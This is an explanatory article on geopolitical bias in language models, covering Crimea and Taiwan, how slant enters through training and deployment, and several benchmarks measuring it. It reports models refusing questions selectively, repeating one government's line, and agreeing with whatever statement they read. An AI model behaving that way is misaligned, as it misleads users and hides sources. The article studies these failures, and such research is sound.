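# Political Bias in Language Models on Geopolitical Questions, and the Responsibility of the Companies That Deploy Them

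## Disputed questions, and what counts as a slanted answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. People ask them much of what they used to look up in encyclopedias and search engines, including questions on which governments disagree, such as where a border runs, who started a war, or whether a territory is a country. Geopolitical slant is a systematic tendency of a model's answers to favour one state's position, government or account of events over another's. One lopsided reply is weak evidence of slant, because models pick their words partly at random. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that even a model that is neutral on average can give a biased answer in a particular case.

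### How an answer comes about

The developer, meaning the company that trains the model, first collects a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts that text well. The result is a base model, which does little more than continue text. Given the words "Crimea is part of", it will tend to produce whatever most often followed them in its training text, and this differs between Russian and Ukrainian text. A slant can therefore enter at this stage even if no one at the company has thought about Crimea.

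In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the base model further on example answers and ratings of answers. This turns it into an assistant that answers some questions, declines others and keeps a certain tone. The people who write the examples and give the ratings have views of their own. Fisher and colleagues add that bias from training data and human feedback is often unintended, but that some of it comes from people who mean to shape the output.

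The finished model then goes into a product. The company that offers the product, called the deployer, writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that come before every conversation and that users usually do not see. The prompt can include an instruction, found in some companies' neutrality policies, to keep personal opinions out of political answers. Many products also have web retrieval, in which software searches the web while the model is answering and gives it the pages it finds. An answer about last night's shelling then depends heavily on whose reporting the search found.

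A deployer can also put filters around the model. In February 2026, Ko asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan, in Chinese and in English, for *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026). Ko sits in Taiwan's parliament, which is relevant when interpreting the results. When asked "Is Taiwan a country?", the service running Qwen3 Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, returned an error code instead of an answer. Ko takes this as a sign that a filter on the server stopped the question before it reached the model.

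The developer controls the training text and the post-training, and the deployer controls the system prompt, the search and the outer filters. Often one company does both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A start-up that rents someone else's model controls only the later stages. If it instead uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further, it can also redo part of the post-training. Outsiders see only the answer and usually cannot tell which stage produced the slant, so it is hard to say which company should be held responsible.

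### Fact, legal status and judgement

Crimea is a Black Sea peninsula that the Soviet leadership transferred from the Russian to the Ukrainian republic in 1954. It stayed with Ukraine when the Soviet Union broke up. Russian forces took control of it in early 2014, and Russia annexed it after a referendum on 16 March. In July 2026 Ukraine was stepping up its attacks there to cut the peninsula off from Russian supplies, according to AFP's *Russian-annexed peninsula* (2026).

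Who administers Crimea is a question of settled fact. Russia does, and officials in Kyiv would agree, though they would say "occupies".

Whose territory Crimea is is a question of legal status, and a complete answer has to include "according to whom". On 27 March 2014 the UN General Assembly voted by 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution that called on states not to recognise any change in Crimea's status. UN News' *Backing Ukraine's territorial integrity, UN Assembly declares Crimea referendum invalid* (2014) quotes the Assembly as saying that the referendum "has no validity". Russia's representative argued in the debate that the people of Crimea had exercised their right to self-determination and that Crimea's transfer to Ukraine in 1954 had been arbitrary (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Calling upon States Not to Recognize Changes*, 2014).

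Facts bear on who is to blame, but the answer is a matter of judgement and can't be looked up. In that same debate, Ukraine's acting foreign minister blamed Russia, saying it had broken its promise to respect Ukraine's borders. The Russian representative blamed radicals, saying they had overthrown the government in Kyiv. Cuba's representative condemned Western double standards and the expansion of NATO.

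Users can mix facts, legal claims and judgements in one question, as in "Why did Russia take Crimea back?" It is a fact that Russia took Crimea, but "back" implies that Crimea was rightfully Russian, which is a claim about legal status. The user may be asking for Russia's motive or for a justification, and answering the second requires a judgement. A model that replies with just a list of reasons implies that the legal claim is true.

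Even factual questions, such as which country controls a territory, are not always settled. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) compiled BorderLines, a dataset of 251 disputed territories, and could name a single controlling country for only 161 of them.

### The forms a slant can take

- Refusal: asked whether Taiwan is a country, the chatbot replies that it cannot discuss political topics.
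- Omission: an answer gives the result of the Crimean referendum and leaves out the General Assembly's vote eleven days later.
- Choice of names: "Taiwan, Province of China" in place of "Taiwan".
- Framing: an account of a court case opens with the claims that one side lost and puts the claims it won in the last line.
- Acceptance of a loaded premise: asked what followed "the Western-backed coup" in Kyiv, the model lists the events and lets "coup" stand.
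- Outright verdict: "Taiwan has been an inseparable part of China's territory since ancient times", a sentence Ko found in the written-out reasoning of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

A verdict is easy to spot, but the other forms of slant are harder to notice, partly because every sentence in such an answer can be true. Refusal is slanted when a model declines questions that embarrass one government but answers the same questions about another. Names can also be slanted without political intent. Ko suspects that models learn "Province of China" partly from airline and hotel websites, which take it from an international standard for country codes.

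A chatbot that faithfully summarises a text will pass on its framing, which can differ between accounts of the same event. In June 2026 an arbitration award became public in a suit that Ukraine had brought against Russia over the waters around Crimea. The tribunal rejected most of Ukraine's claims and awarded no compensation, but it found that Russia had not properly assessed the environmental impact of its bridge across the Kerch Strait, according to *Суд у Гаазі визнав незаконність Керченського мосту, але позов України задовольнив частково* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The Russian foreign ministry presented this as a convincing victory. An article by the Russian state outlet RT, reprinted in Europe Sun as *Hague tribunal rejects Ukraines Crimea claims*, says the tribunal rejected "attempts to challenge Moscow's sovereignty over Crimea" and describes Crimea as simply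 "joining" Russia after a "Western-backed Maidan coup". In Ukrinform's *Arbitration tribunal confirms Ukraine's rights as coastal state*, the Ukrainian foreign ministry presented the award as further confirmation that Russia disregards international law.

### Four standards of neutrality

Calling an answer slanted implies some unslanted answer to compare it with, and philosophers have long doubted that a fully neutral one exists. John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. As *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts, he thought it impossible to achieve all three together and gave up on neutrality of effect. Fisher and colleagues add that staying silent doesn't solve the problem, since a neutral stance in an international conflict often helps the stronger state. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree. That seems right,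 but the degrees could measure at least four different things.

**The same answer in every language.** Fisher and colleagues write a general version of this standard as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that model M should give roughly the same answer to question x under circumstances K and L, such as when one user writes in Russian and another in Ukrainian. Li and colleagues argue for applying the standard to territory. Customs can differ between cultures without contradiction, so a model may reasonably describe weddings differently to different users. But if it says in Spanish that the Spanish-held city of Ceuta belongs to Spain and in Arabic that it belongs to Morocco, it has misinformed at least one group of users. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, found that changing the language of the question was enough to change how three models assessed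 the war in Ukraine. A tester can apply the standard without taking a view on who owns what, but a model that repeats one government's line in every language passes. Qwen3 Max got identical marks in Chinese and English on all ten of Ko's questions, failing every one in both languages. Where it did answer, its replies included the claim that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China".

**Deference to international bodies.** The United Nations and international courts have at least some standing to settle borders, which a company in California or Hangzhou does not. Their decisions are public, so anyone can check whether a model reports them correctly. But these bodies consist of states, or depend on the consent of states, and they often don't rule on the question the user asked. For example, the tribunal in the arbitration over Crimea's waters held before its final award that it lacked jurisdiction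 over any claim that would require a ruling on sovereignty over Crimea, as the law firm Aceris Law explains. In the final award, it took up Ukraine's complaint about the re-registration of two drilling rigs because it could do so without addressing sovereignty, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Dispute Concerning Coastal State Rights in the Black Sea, Sea of Azov* (2026). A model that defers to this tribunal therefore has no ruling to report on who owns Crimea.

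In a **balanced presentation of claims**, the model sets out what each side holds and leaves the verdict to the user. This respects the user's judgement and suits questions of blame, where reasonable people disagree. Fisher and colleagues call this approach reasonable pluralism, after Rawls, and acknowledge that somebody has to decide which views count as reasonable. Long lists of positions also tire readers, and equal space can make a weak claim look as good as a strong one.

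**One standard is accuracy, even where it displeases one side.** People use chatbots to find out what is true, and some official claims are false. The claim that the tribunal rejected a challenge to Russian sovereignty over Crimea is false, because the tribunal had declined to rule on sovereignty. A balanced summary of what the two ministries said about the award would not tell the reader this. But accuracy cannot settle matters of judgement, and it does not determine which true statements a model should include. Fisher and colleagues give an example: if a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the model replies with the current share, the user may take the figure as an endorsement.

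### Crimea and Taiwan as test cases

Taiwan's background differs from Crimea's in nearly every respect. The government of the Republic of China has ruled the island since 1949, and it now has elected leaders and its own military and currency. The People's Republic of China claims the island and has not ruled out force. The Republic of China lost China's seat at the United Nations to the People's Republic in 1971. Only 12 governments have formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, according to Greater Belize Media's *Taiwan's Shrinking Circle of Allies Includes Belize* (2026). Three of them, Paraguay, Eswatini and Palau, asked the General Assembly in September 2026 to let Taiwan in, according to Focus Taiwan's *Paraguay, Eswatini, Palau advocate for Taiwan's inclusion in UN* (2026).

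| Standard | "Is Crimea part of Russia?" | "Is Taiwan a country?" |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in every language | Yes or no, if the answer is the same in Russian, Ukrainian and English | Yes or no, if the answer is the same in Chinese and English |
| Deference to international bodies | No, by the General Assembly's vote of 2014 | Not a UN member, and only 12 governments have formal relations with it |
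| Balanced presentation | Russia calls it a reunification; Ukraine calls it an illegal annexation | Taipei describes a sovereign state; Beijing describes a part of China |
| Accuracy | Russia governs it; 100 states voted against recognising the change | It governs itself as a state would; few states formally recognise it |

On Crimea, a careful answer can come close to meeting all four. It would say that Russia controls the territory, then report the UN vote, then give Russia's argument, in that order and in every language. People could still disagree about whether the Russian position should get half the space or a share closer to its 11 votes out of 193 members. In the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Territorial integrity of Ukraine* (2014), 100 states voted in favour, just over half the membership. China, India, Brazil and South Africa abstained, and 24 states did not vote. The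 same tally could be summarised as "the world rejected the annexation" or as "nearly half the world declined to condemn it".

Taiwan is harder because effective government and diplomatic recognition support different answers, as they do for Crimea. A model that always goes by who governs will favour Moscow on Crimea and Taipei on Taiwan. A model that always goes by recognition will favour Kyiv on Crimea and lean towards Beijing on Taiwan, though not fully support it, since a government can withhold recognition from Taipei without accepting Beijing's claim. Many people in Western countries would like the answers to favour Kyiv and Taipei, but neither rule produces both results. A rule against changing borders by force might. But Russia would answer that Crimeans chose to join it, and Beijing that Taiwan is an internal matter, so a developer who adopts that rule has taken a position, though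 perhaps a good one.

Ko's results depend heavily on what the test counts as a slanted answer. An answer passes only if it acknowledges Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and contains none of a list of phrases such as "province of China" and "One China principle". Taken literally, this rule fails an answer that sets out both claims and attributes one of those phrases to Beijing, as a balanced answer should. An official in Beijing marking the same transcripts would presumably fail the two models that got full marks from Ko. The headline figure also depends on how bias is defined. Ko reports language bias in 15 of the 17 models, but in the results table only 12 received different marks in Chinese and English on at least one question. The other three, including Qwen3 Max, can be among the 15 only because they fell short of full marks.

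## How a model's geopolitical slant is measured

Ko had to decide which answers about Taiwan were right before marking any of them. Most other tests avoid this by comparing a model's answers with each other. The tester asks the same question in two languages, swaps the two countries in a story, or reverses a statement, then checks whether the change affected the answer when it should not have. Each comparison catches some kinds of slant and misses others.

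### The same border in several languages

The final version of BorderLines, Li and colleagues' dataset of disputed territories, has 726 multiple-choice questions in 49 languages. The list of territories comes from the May 2023 version of an English Wikipedia article, limited to current disputes over land. Every question has the same form, for example "Is Ceuta a territory of A) Spain or B) Morocco?", and the model receives each question in the language of each claimant and in English.

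Suppose Wikipedia lists Spain as the country in control of a territory, and a model asked who the territory belongs to answers "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic. The scoring starts from a concurrence score (CS), which is 100 if two answers name the same country and 0 if they don't.

- **Factual recall** compares the English answer with Wikipedia. Both say Spain, so the score is 100.
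- **Bias** is ΔCS = (Con − Non) / Non. Con compares Wikipedia with the answer in the controlling country's language, here Spanish, and comes to 100. Non does the same for the other claimants' languages, here only Arabic, and comes to 0.
- **Consistency** is the average CS over all pairs of answers. Spanish and English agree and the other two pairs don't, which gives (100 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 33.

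The bias formula divides by Non, which is 0 for Ceuta, so it has no value for Ceuta alone and works only on averages over many territories. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 named the controlling country 76.9% of the time in that country's language and 63.2% of the time in the other claimants' languages. Its bias was therefore (76.9 − 63.2) / 63.2, or about 22%, where an unbiased model would score 0.

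The results are dated, since the main models tested are from 2023 or earlier. The smallest version of BLOOM, an open-weight model, had a bias of 115%. GPT-4 was much less biased, but it still assigned Crimea to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. When Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper, its bias fell to 10% and it assigned Crimea to Ukraine in both languages. When they instructed it to answer as a citizen of the country whose language they were using, its bias rose to 34%. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) reused the questions in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, putting them to four models from 2024 to test how supplying state media beforehand affects a model's answers.

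BorderLines is good at detecting answers that change with the language, but much worse at judging the answers themselves. When asked about Crimea in Russian, GPT-4 answered "Russia" and added that the international community does not recognise the annexation, but the score records only "Russia". The instructions also required GPT-4 to always pick a country and avoid "Unknown", which ruled out a balanced presentation.

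Another problem is that models are asked whose territory a place is, while the answer key lists who controls it. A model that consistently answers according to international recognition therefore loses marks for factual recall. The key also depends on the judgment of Wikipedia's editors. Of the 181 territories in both the August 2021 and May 2023 versions of the article, 21 changed between a named controller and "Unknown" because an editor had reconsidered.

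### Forced choice and log-odds

BorderLines records which country a model picks but not how strongly it leans that way. A finer method uses the probabilities a model computes for every possible next word. If the only permitted answers are A and B, the tester can take the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, ln(P(A) / P(B)). The result, called the log-odds, is 0 if the two answers are equally likely. A value of +1 means about 2.7 to 1 in favour of A, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

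Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, used this score to compare base models with the assistants developers made from them. They wrote 79 short conflict stories with blanks for two countries. In one, a military aircraft of the first country enters the second country's airspace, the second country shoots it down, and the two disagree about whether the intrusion was a mistake. The model then has to choose which country acted more justifiably.

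Many models have a habit of choosing the first option, or the second, whatever it says. Asking every question in both orders removes this. Take an invented model whose habit of choosing A is worth +1.0 and whose preference for China over Japan is worth +0.5:

| Order of the options | Log-odds of A over B | Likelier answer | Score for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = China, B = Japan | 1.0 + 0.5 = +1.5 | China, 82% | +1.5 |
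| A = Japan, B = China | 1.0 − 0.5 = +0.5 | Japan, 62% | −0.5 |
| Average of the two | | | +0.5 |

The habit cancels out and the preference for China remains. Someone who counted only the likelier answer each time would get one for China and one for Japan, and conclude that the model was neutral. Something like this happened with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which tended to choose B. When Bladon and Bent let it reason for a sentence or two before answering, its choices averaged +0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1, but its log-odds still favoured China by 0.84.

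The researchers also swapped the roles, so that each country appeared as both intruder and defender, and asked which country acted less justifiably as well as which acted more justifiably. A model with a real preference for China should name China more often when asked which country acted more justifiably, and less often when asked the opposite. Only 31 of the 79 stories passed this check in at least 70% of the model-language combinations, and the main results are based on those 31.

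The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their commercial models. The model must also be likely to answer with A or B. The base model Mistral 7B gave the two letters a combined probability of 0.0004 in English, so its score reflects very little of what it was likely to write. Finally, the countries in a story must be interchangeable, which excludes Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen, where, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge, Chinese developers' preferences are probably strongest.

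### Balanced keying

A model may also seem slanted because it agrees with whatever it reads. Survey researchers have the same problem with people, so they include statements that take opposite positions, a technique called balanced keying. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this technique to disputes between the United States and China.

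One test uses a statement and its reverse for each of seven topics: Taiwan, trade, the South China Sea, Xinjiang, China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, technology, and the dominance of the dollar. The Taiwan statement is that a formal American commitment to defend the island would stabilise the Taiwan Strait more than destabilise it. The reverse is that it would destabilise the strait more. The model chooses one of four answers to each statement, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and each answer gets a score from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US).

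Agreeing with the first Taiwan statement counts as +1, and agreeing with its reverse counts as −1. The net bias is the average of the two scores. A model that agrees with both statements gets (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, and a model that agrees with the first but disagrees with the reverse gets (1 + 1) / 2 = +1. The swing is half the difference between the two scores and is meant to capture how readily the model agrees. It is 1 for the model that agrees with both statements and 0 for the other.

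Five of the 11 models came from Chinese companies, five from American companies, and one from the French company Mistral. Each model received every statement 64 times, in English and in Mandarin, with varying opening and closing phrases. The total was 11 × 7 × 2 × 2 × 64 = 19,712 responses.

Topic explained 9.2% of the variation in the answers, the developer's home country 9.1%, and the language of the question 8.8%. The direction of the statement explained only 0.13%, as expected if the balancing works. The effects of country and language mostly add together, so a Chinese model asked in English can give answers similar to those of an American model asked in Mandarin.

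All five Chinese models leaned towards China, averaging −0.75. The American models averaged +0.12 and fell on both sides of zero. The gap between the two groups was small on the dollar (0.14), where both groups leaned towards China, and largest on Taiwan (1.50). Switching from English to Mandarin moved all 11 models towards China, by 0.84 on average. Guey and colleagues repeated the test in Portuguese to check whether any foreign language would have this effect, and found a shift of only 0.12.

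The language result is the most convincing of these because it compares each model with itself. The home-country result rests on one model per developer, so it cannot separate the effect of a model being Chinese from the effect of its being made by DeepSeek or Alibaba. The 64 repetitions do not make up for having only one pair of statements per topic. The "Taiwan" score measures responses about American security guarantees, and a model's answers could cast doubt on whether these stabilise the strait while strongly agreeing that Taiwan is a country.

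Guey and colleagues emphasize a comparison between Mistral and Qwen. Both had a swing of 0.22, but Qwen's net bias was −0.73 and Mistral's was close to zero. They conclude that the two models are equally agreeable but only Qwen is slanted. The difference in net bias holds up, but it is doubtful that the models are equally agreeable. Before any adjustment for direction, Mistral's agreement with the statements averaged 1.22 out of 2. Its swing is only 0.22 because agreeing with the first statement counts as pro-US on some topics and pro-China on others, so swings in opposite directions cancel when averaged across topics.

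### Votes at the United Nations

The tests so far use questions that researchers wrote. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, July 2026) instead uses resolutions from the UN General Assembly. Chupilkin gave four models the full text of 5,555 resolutions that the Assembly adopted by divided vote between 1946 and 2025. Each model had to support, oppose or abstain on each resolution, judging only the content and representing no country. The models' votes can then be compared with those of real states.

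He compared models with states in two ways. The simpler one, the S-score, codes opposition as −1, abstention as 0 and support as 1, and over N resolutions computes

S = 1 − Σ(model's vote − state's vote)² / 4N.

If two voters always vote identically, S is 1. If one always supports and the other always opposes, each difference is 2, its square is 4, and S is 0. Pairing an abstention with a vote in favour gives 0.75. S treats every resolution alike, so two voters who support nearly everything will look like close allies.

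The second measure, the ideal point, gives more weight to resolutions that divide states along a common line. Political scientists model a voter's inclination to support a resolution as Z = βθ + ε, where θ is the voter's position on the line, β is how sharply the resolution separates voters at the two ends, and ε is chance. Two thresholds for each resolution convert Z into a vote. They then estimate the positions that best fit the whole voting record. Researchers usually interpret one end of the line as support for the US-led international order and the other as opposition to it.

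| Model | Support, all resolutions | Support where the US voted no and China and Russia yes | Closest permanent Security Council member since 2001, by S-score | The same, by ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 96.1% | China | Russia |
| Gemini | 88.5% | 83.4% | China | Russia |
| Claude Sonnet | 77.8% | 65.2% | China | Russia |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | 36.1% | France | France |

All four models had ideal points farther from the United States than from any other permanent member of the UN Security Council. GPT-5 was 0.25 units from Russia and 2.41 from the United States.

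Adopted resolutions tend to endorse aims that few people reject, so the three American models' closeness to Russia does not show that they are pro-Russian. In 2020, for example, the Assembly passed a resolution on the right to food by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against, and all four models supported it. Chupilkin notes that the sample contains only adopted texts, that he used one English prompt with one answer per resolution, and that a model close to Russia on this line could still disagree with it sharply about Ukraine.

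The resolutions also have no reversed versions, so a habit of agreeing could account for much of GPT-5's record. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) offers a partial check, using 66 resolutions that the UN did not adopt. Four models simulated how states would vote on them, and all four overestimated support from the United States, Britain and France. This fits a general tendency to say yes, though predicting a government's vote is a different task from casting one's own. Three of the models also overestimated China's support, but GPT-4o mini strongly underestimated it.

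DeepSeek's result is harder to explain. It opposed 44.8% of the UN resolutions and voted least like China by S-score, despite the finding that Chinese models lean towards China. The seven topics in the balanced-keying test are all disputes between Washington and Beijing, while many of the UN resolutions concern development, decolonisation or arms control, so a model can side with Beijing on the South China Sea and still oppose many resolutions that China supports.

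### The same conflict with the countries swapped

A vote or a letter doesn't capture wording, and a model can call one army's action an "operation" and another's an "invasion" without choosing a side. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, presented in August 2026) therefore compares whole answers. It uses 61 invented scenarios in which one country breaks international law, for instance by committing a war crime. The model receives each scenario twice, with aggressor and target swapped and everything else unchanged, including place names such as "Eastville". It has to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or defend the target.

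Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads both answers and rates the difference between them from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions: loaded language, the seriousness of the harm, the depth of the arguments, the legal standards applied, and who bears responsibility. The total runs from 0 to 15. Two long answers will always differ somewhat, so half of the 32 country pairs are controls, either fictional countries or pairs without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany. The other half are in conflict or political tension. A model's slant is measured by how much higher it scores on these pairs than on the controls.

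Across 5,600 pairs of prompts, all seven open-weight models scored higher on the real conflicts and tensions than on the controls. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. On average, language contributed most to the difference. The depth of the arguments varied a great deal, but it varied nearly as much for the controls, so a tester without controls would have mistaken that variation for bias. China–Taiwan and Russia–Ukraine had the highest average scores, at 5.33 and 5.24.

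Part of the unequal treatment came from models rejecting the scenario. In 22.3% of the real conflicts and tensions, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for one of the two countries and accepted it for the other. Its score on these pairs fell from 4.96 to 3.27 when Abboud and colleagues excluded refusals and rejected premises. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions, which treats the countries equally but doesn't help someone who wants an answer.

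The total also shows only that a model treats two countries differently, and finding out which one it favours requires a separate analysis. A model that is harsher on Russia in one scenario and on Ukraine in the next can score as high as one that always favours Russia, although only the second has a systematic slant.

### What can distort the results

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) argues that forced-choice questionnaires match almost no actual use, and that they miss models that come to agree with a user who argues one side over several turns. The effect of the format varies by model. In the experiment by Bladon and Bent, Qwen's preference for China fell from +2.91 under forced choice to +0.84 after it had written out its reasons, while Gemma's preference against China grew from −1.01 to −4.65. The direction stayed the same in six of seven models,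 so forced choice is a fair guide to the direction of a model's lean but a poor guide to its strength. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which tested eight open-weight models in 14 languages with questionnaires, found that wording, language and answer format could all change a model's measured political position.

Refusals are hard to score. Guey and colleagues score them as 0, the same as a carefully balanced answer. ByteDance's Seed model stayed neutral or declined in 57.7% of cases, and leaving out those cases moved its score further towards China, to −1.70. But leaving refusals out can distort results too. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a test on Swiss referendums, Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh. It had refused 42% of the Romansh questions, however, and counting those as no would lower the 82% to about 48%. Formatting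 can also look like a refusal. The Chinese model GLM 4 seemed to avoid both A and B in the log-odds test because it started a new line before giving its answer.

Comparisons between languages depend on the quality of the translations. Li and colleagues used Google Translate, which often struggled with place names in less common languages. To reduce these errors, they translated the sentence pattern and the names separately, though this introduced some grammatical mistakes. Bladon and Bent used Claude to translate their stories, and they warn that its choice of words could carry a slant. Translating the answers is even riskier. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked about disputes such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Aegean islands in the local languages, translated the replies into English and then had a language model identify the stance.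 A loaded term in Greek or Turkish can easily become a neutral one in English. Guey and colleagues took more care with their statements, translating them back and having people resolve the discrepancies.

When a language model grades the answers, its own slant can affect the results. Guey and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, the most pro-US of the models they tested, but it graded under 8% of the answers, and a Chinese model gave the same grade in 97.9% of those cases. For Poli-Bias, Abboud and colleagues hid the country names from the grader, which barely changed the scores. A second grader was harsher throughout but ranked the models almost identically. On a random sample, the main grader agreed with two human annotators nearly as well as they agreed with each other. A grader might also favor its own answers. *Clash of Languages* (2026) checked this for Gemini 3 Flash and found that it rated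 its own answers as even-handed 0.45 percentage points less often than two other graders did. These checks make the rankings of models fairly trustworthy, but they are weaker evidence that any single answer was scored correctly.

A more serious gap is that nearly all of these tests bypass the product people use. Researchers send questions through a developer interface, known as an API, or run open-weight models on their own computers, which leaves out the consumer app's system prompt, web search and memory of the user. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that chatbot users never encounter the API, but that researchers use it because studying the chat interface is difficult and expensive. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. An API test that finds no slant is therefore evidence about the developer's model,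 but it doesn't show that the deployer's product has none.

Models also change faster than researchers publish. Companies update many of them without notice, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* warns, so even a named model can change between two tests. In January 2024, OpenAI withdrew two of the GPT-3 models in the BorderLines study, five months before Li and colleagues published the final version at a conference. They ran the questions again on the replacement OpenAI recommended, and its bias score was 64%, compared with 17% for the better of the two withdrawn models.

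## How training text and the language of a question shape the answer

When Guey and colleagues put the same statements to 11 models in English and in Mandarin, every model, including the American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Mandarin. American companies have no obvious reason to want this, so a more likely cause is that the models learned Chinese from text that the Chinese government had written, selected or censored. Most of the evidence for this comes from the six studies in *State media control influences large language models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026.

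### Who supplies the text

Developers need enormous amounts of text, and good text is expensive, so they take much of it from the open web using crawlers, which are programs that download web pages in bulk. Newspapers that depend on subscriptions put their articles behind paywalls, and some, including the *New York Times*, are suing to stop AI companies from using their work without payment. State-owned newspapers are under less pressure to make money and often leave their articles free to read. Governments that control the press also delete critical articles and posts, and fear of trouble keeps people from writing others, which leaves less criticism for crawlers to collect.

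The imbalance is especially large for text about Taiwan, because mainland China has about 60 times as many people as Taiwan. Ko adds that Taiwan treats copyright infringement as a crime, which may deter developers from training on Taiwanese text.

The language of a question affects the answer because models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Chinese and English use different ones. What a model learns from Chinese text therefore affects its answers in Chinese most. If someone asks about Xi Jinping in English, the answer rests mainly on English text, but if someone in Vancouver asks the same question in Chinese, it rests much more on text from mainland China, even though neither the user nor the developer is there.

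Waight and colleagues expect this kind of influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language that is scarce in the training data and little spoken abroad. The institution doesn't have to be a propaganda office, since they also found signs, in a smaller test on national vaccination schedules, that official health information shapes answers in much the same way. They think the influence of state media on models has so far been unintentional, though governments that notice it may start trying to influence models on purpose.

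"Large language models separate the message from the messenger," says Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026). A reader of the *People's Daily* knows that it is the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, but a chatbot user who receives the same claim has no way of knowing where it came from unless the chatbot found it through a live web search and cites the page.

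### State text in the training data

The researchers first had to show that models are trained on state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected, wherever it appears. They assembled two collections of it. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

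They then searched for this text in CulturaX, an open training dataset cleaned from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. CulturaX contains about 189 million documents in Chinese. They scored the overlap between two documents by the five-word sequences they shared, from 0 for none towards 1 as they shared more, and counted pairs that scored at least 0.2 as matches. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

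About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Most of the matching documents share passages with state-coordinated media rather than reprinting it, often because officials and journalists all over China use the same set phrases. Only 12% came from websites that the researchers could identify as government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. A developer that blocked every known state outlet would therefore still collect most of this text.

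When Waight and colleagues searched the data for state-scripted news and Chinese Wikipedia text in the same way, the state-scripted news was about 12 times as common. That is a large difference, given that the collections of state and Wikipedia text were of similar size. Princeton SPIA reports a ratio of 41, but that figure counts state text wherever it appears and Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own pages.

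OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models. A model trained on many copies of a sentence can sometimes complete it from memory. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each, and counted how often the models reproduced the rest nearly word for word. The models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. One phrase reproduced exactly combines the Communist Party slogans "Four Consciousnesses", "Four Confidences" and "Two Upholds".

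Slogans like these appear on countless websites, so a model's ability to complete one does not show where the model learned it. But the researchers also got models to reproduce some randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles, which is better evidence that whole articles were in the training data.

### What scripted news did to Llama

A model can contain a text without that text affecting its answers. To test for an effect, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its training on Chinese documents. This is the only one of the six studies in which they changed the training text themselves, so any claim about cause depends mostly on it.

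The researchers made three versions of the model. They trained one on news articles that the government had scripted. They trained another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, which covered similar topics, came from the same years and were of similar length. They trained the third on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluding documents that matched state-coordinated media. They saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave all the copies the same post-training in English so that they could answer questions.

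GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with the answers of a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training. If the Chinese documents had made no difference, the copy's answer should have been the more favourable one about half the time. After just 6,400 scripted articles, it was the more favourable one nearly 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less. By the end of the training, the versions disagreed about basic facts of Chinese politics:

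| Further training on | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?", asked in Chinese |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| 64,000 ordinary web pages | Yes, it is an autocratic state under the Communist Party |
| 64,000 unscripted news articles | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
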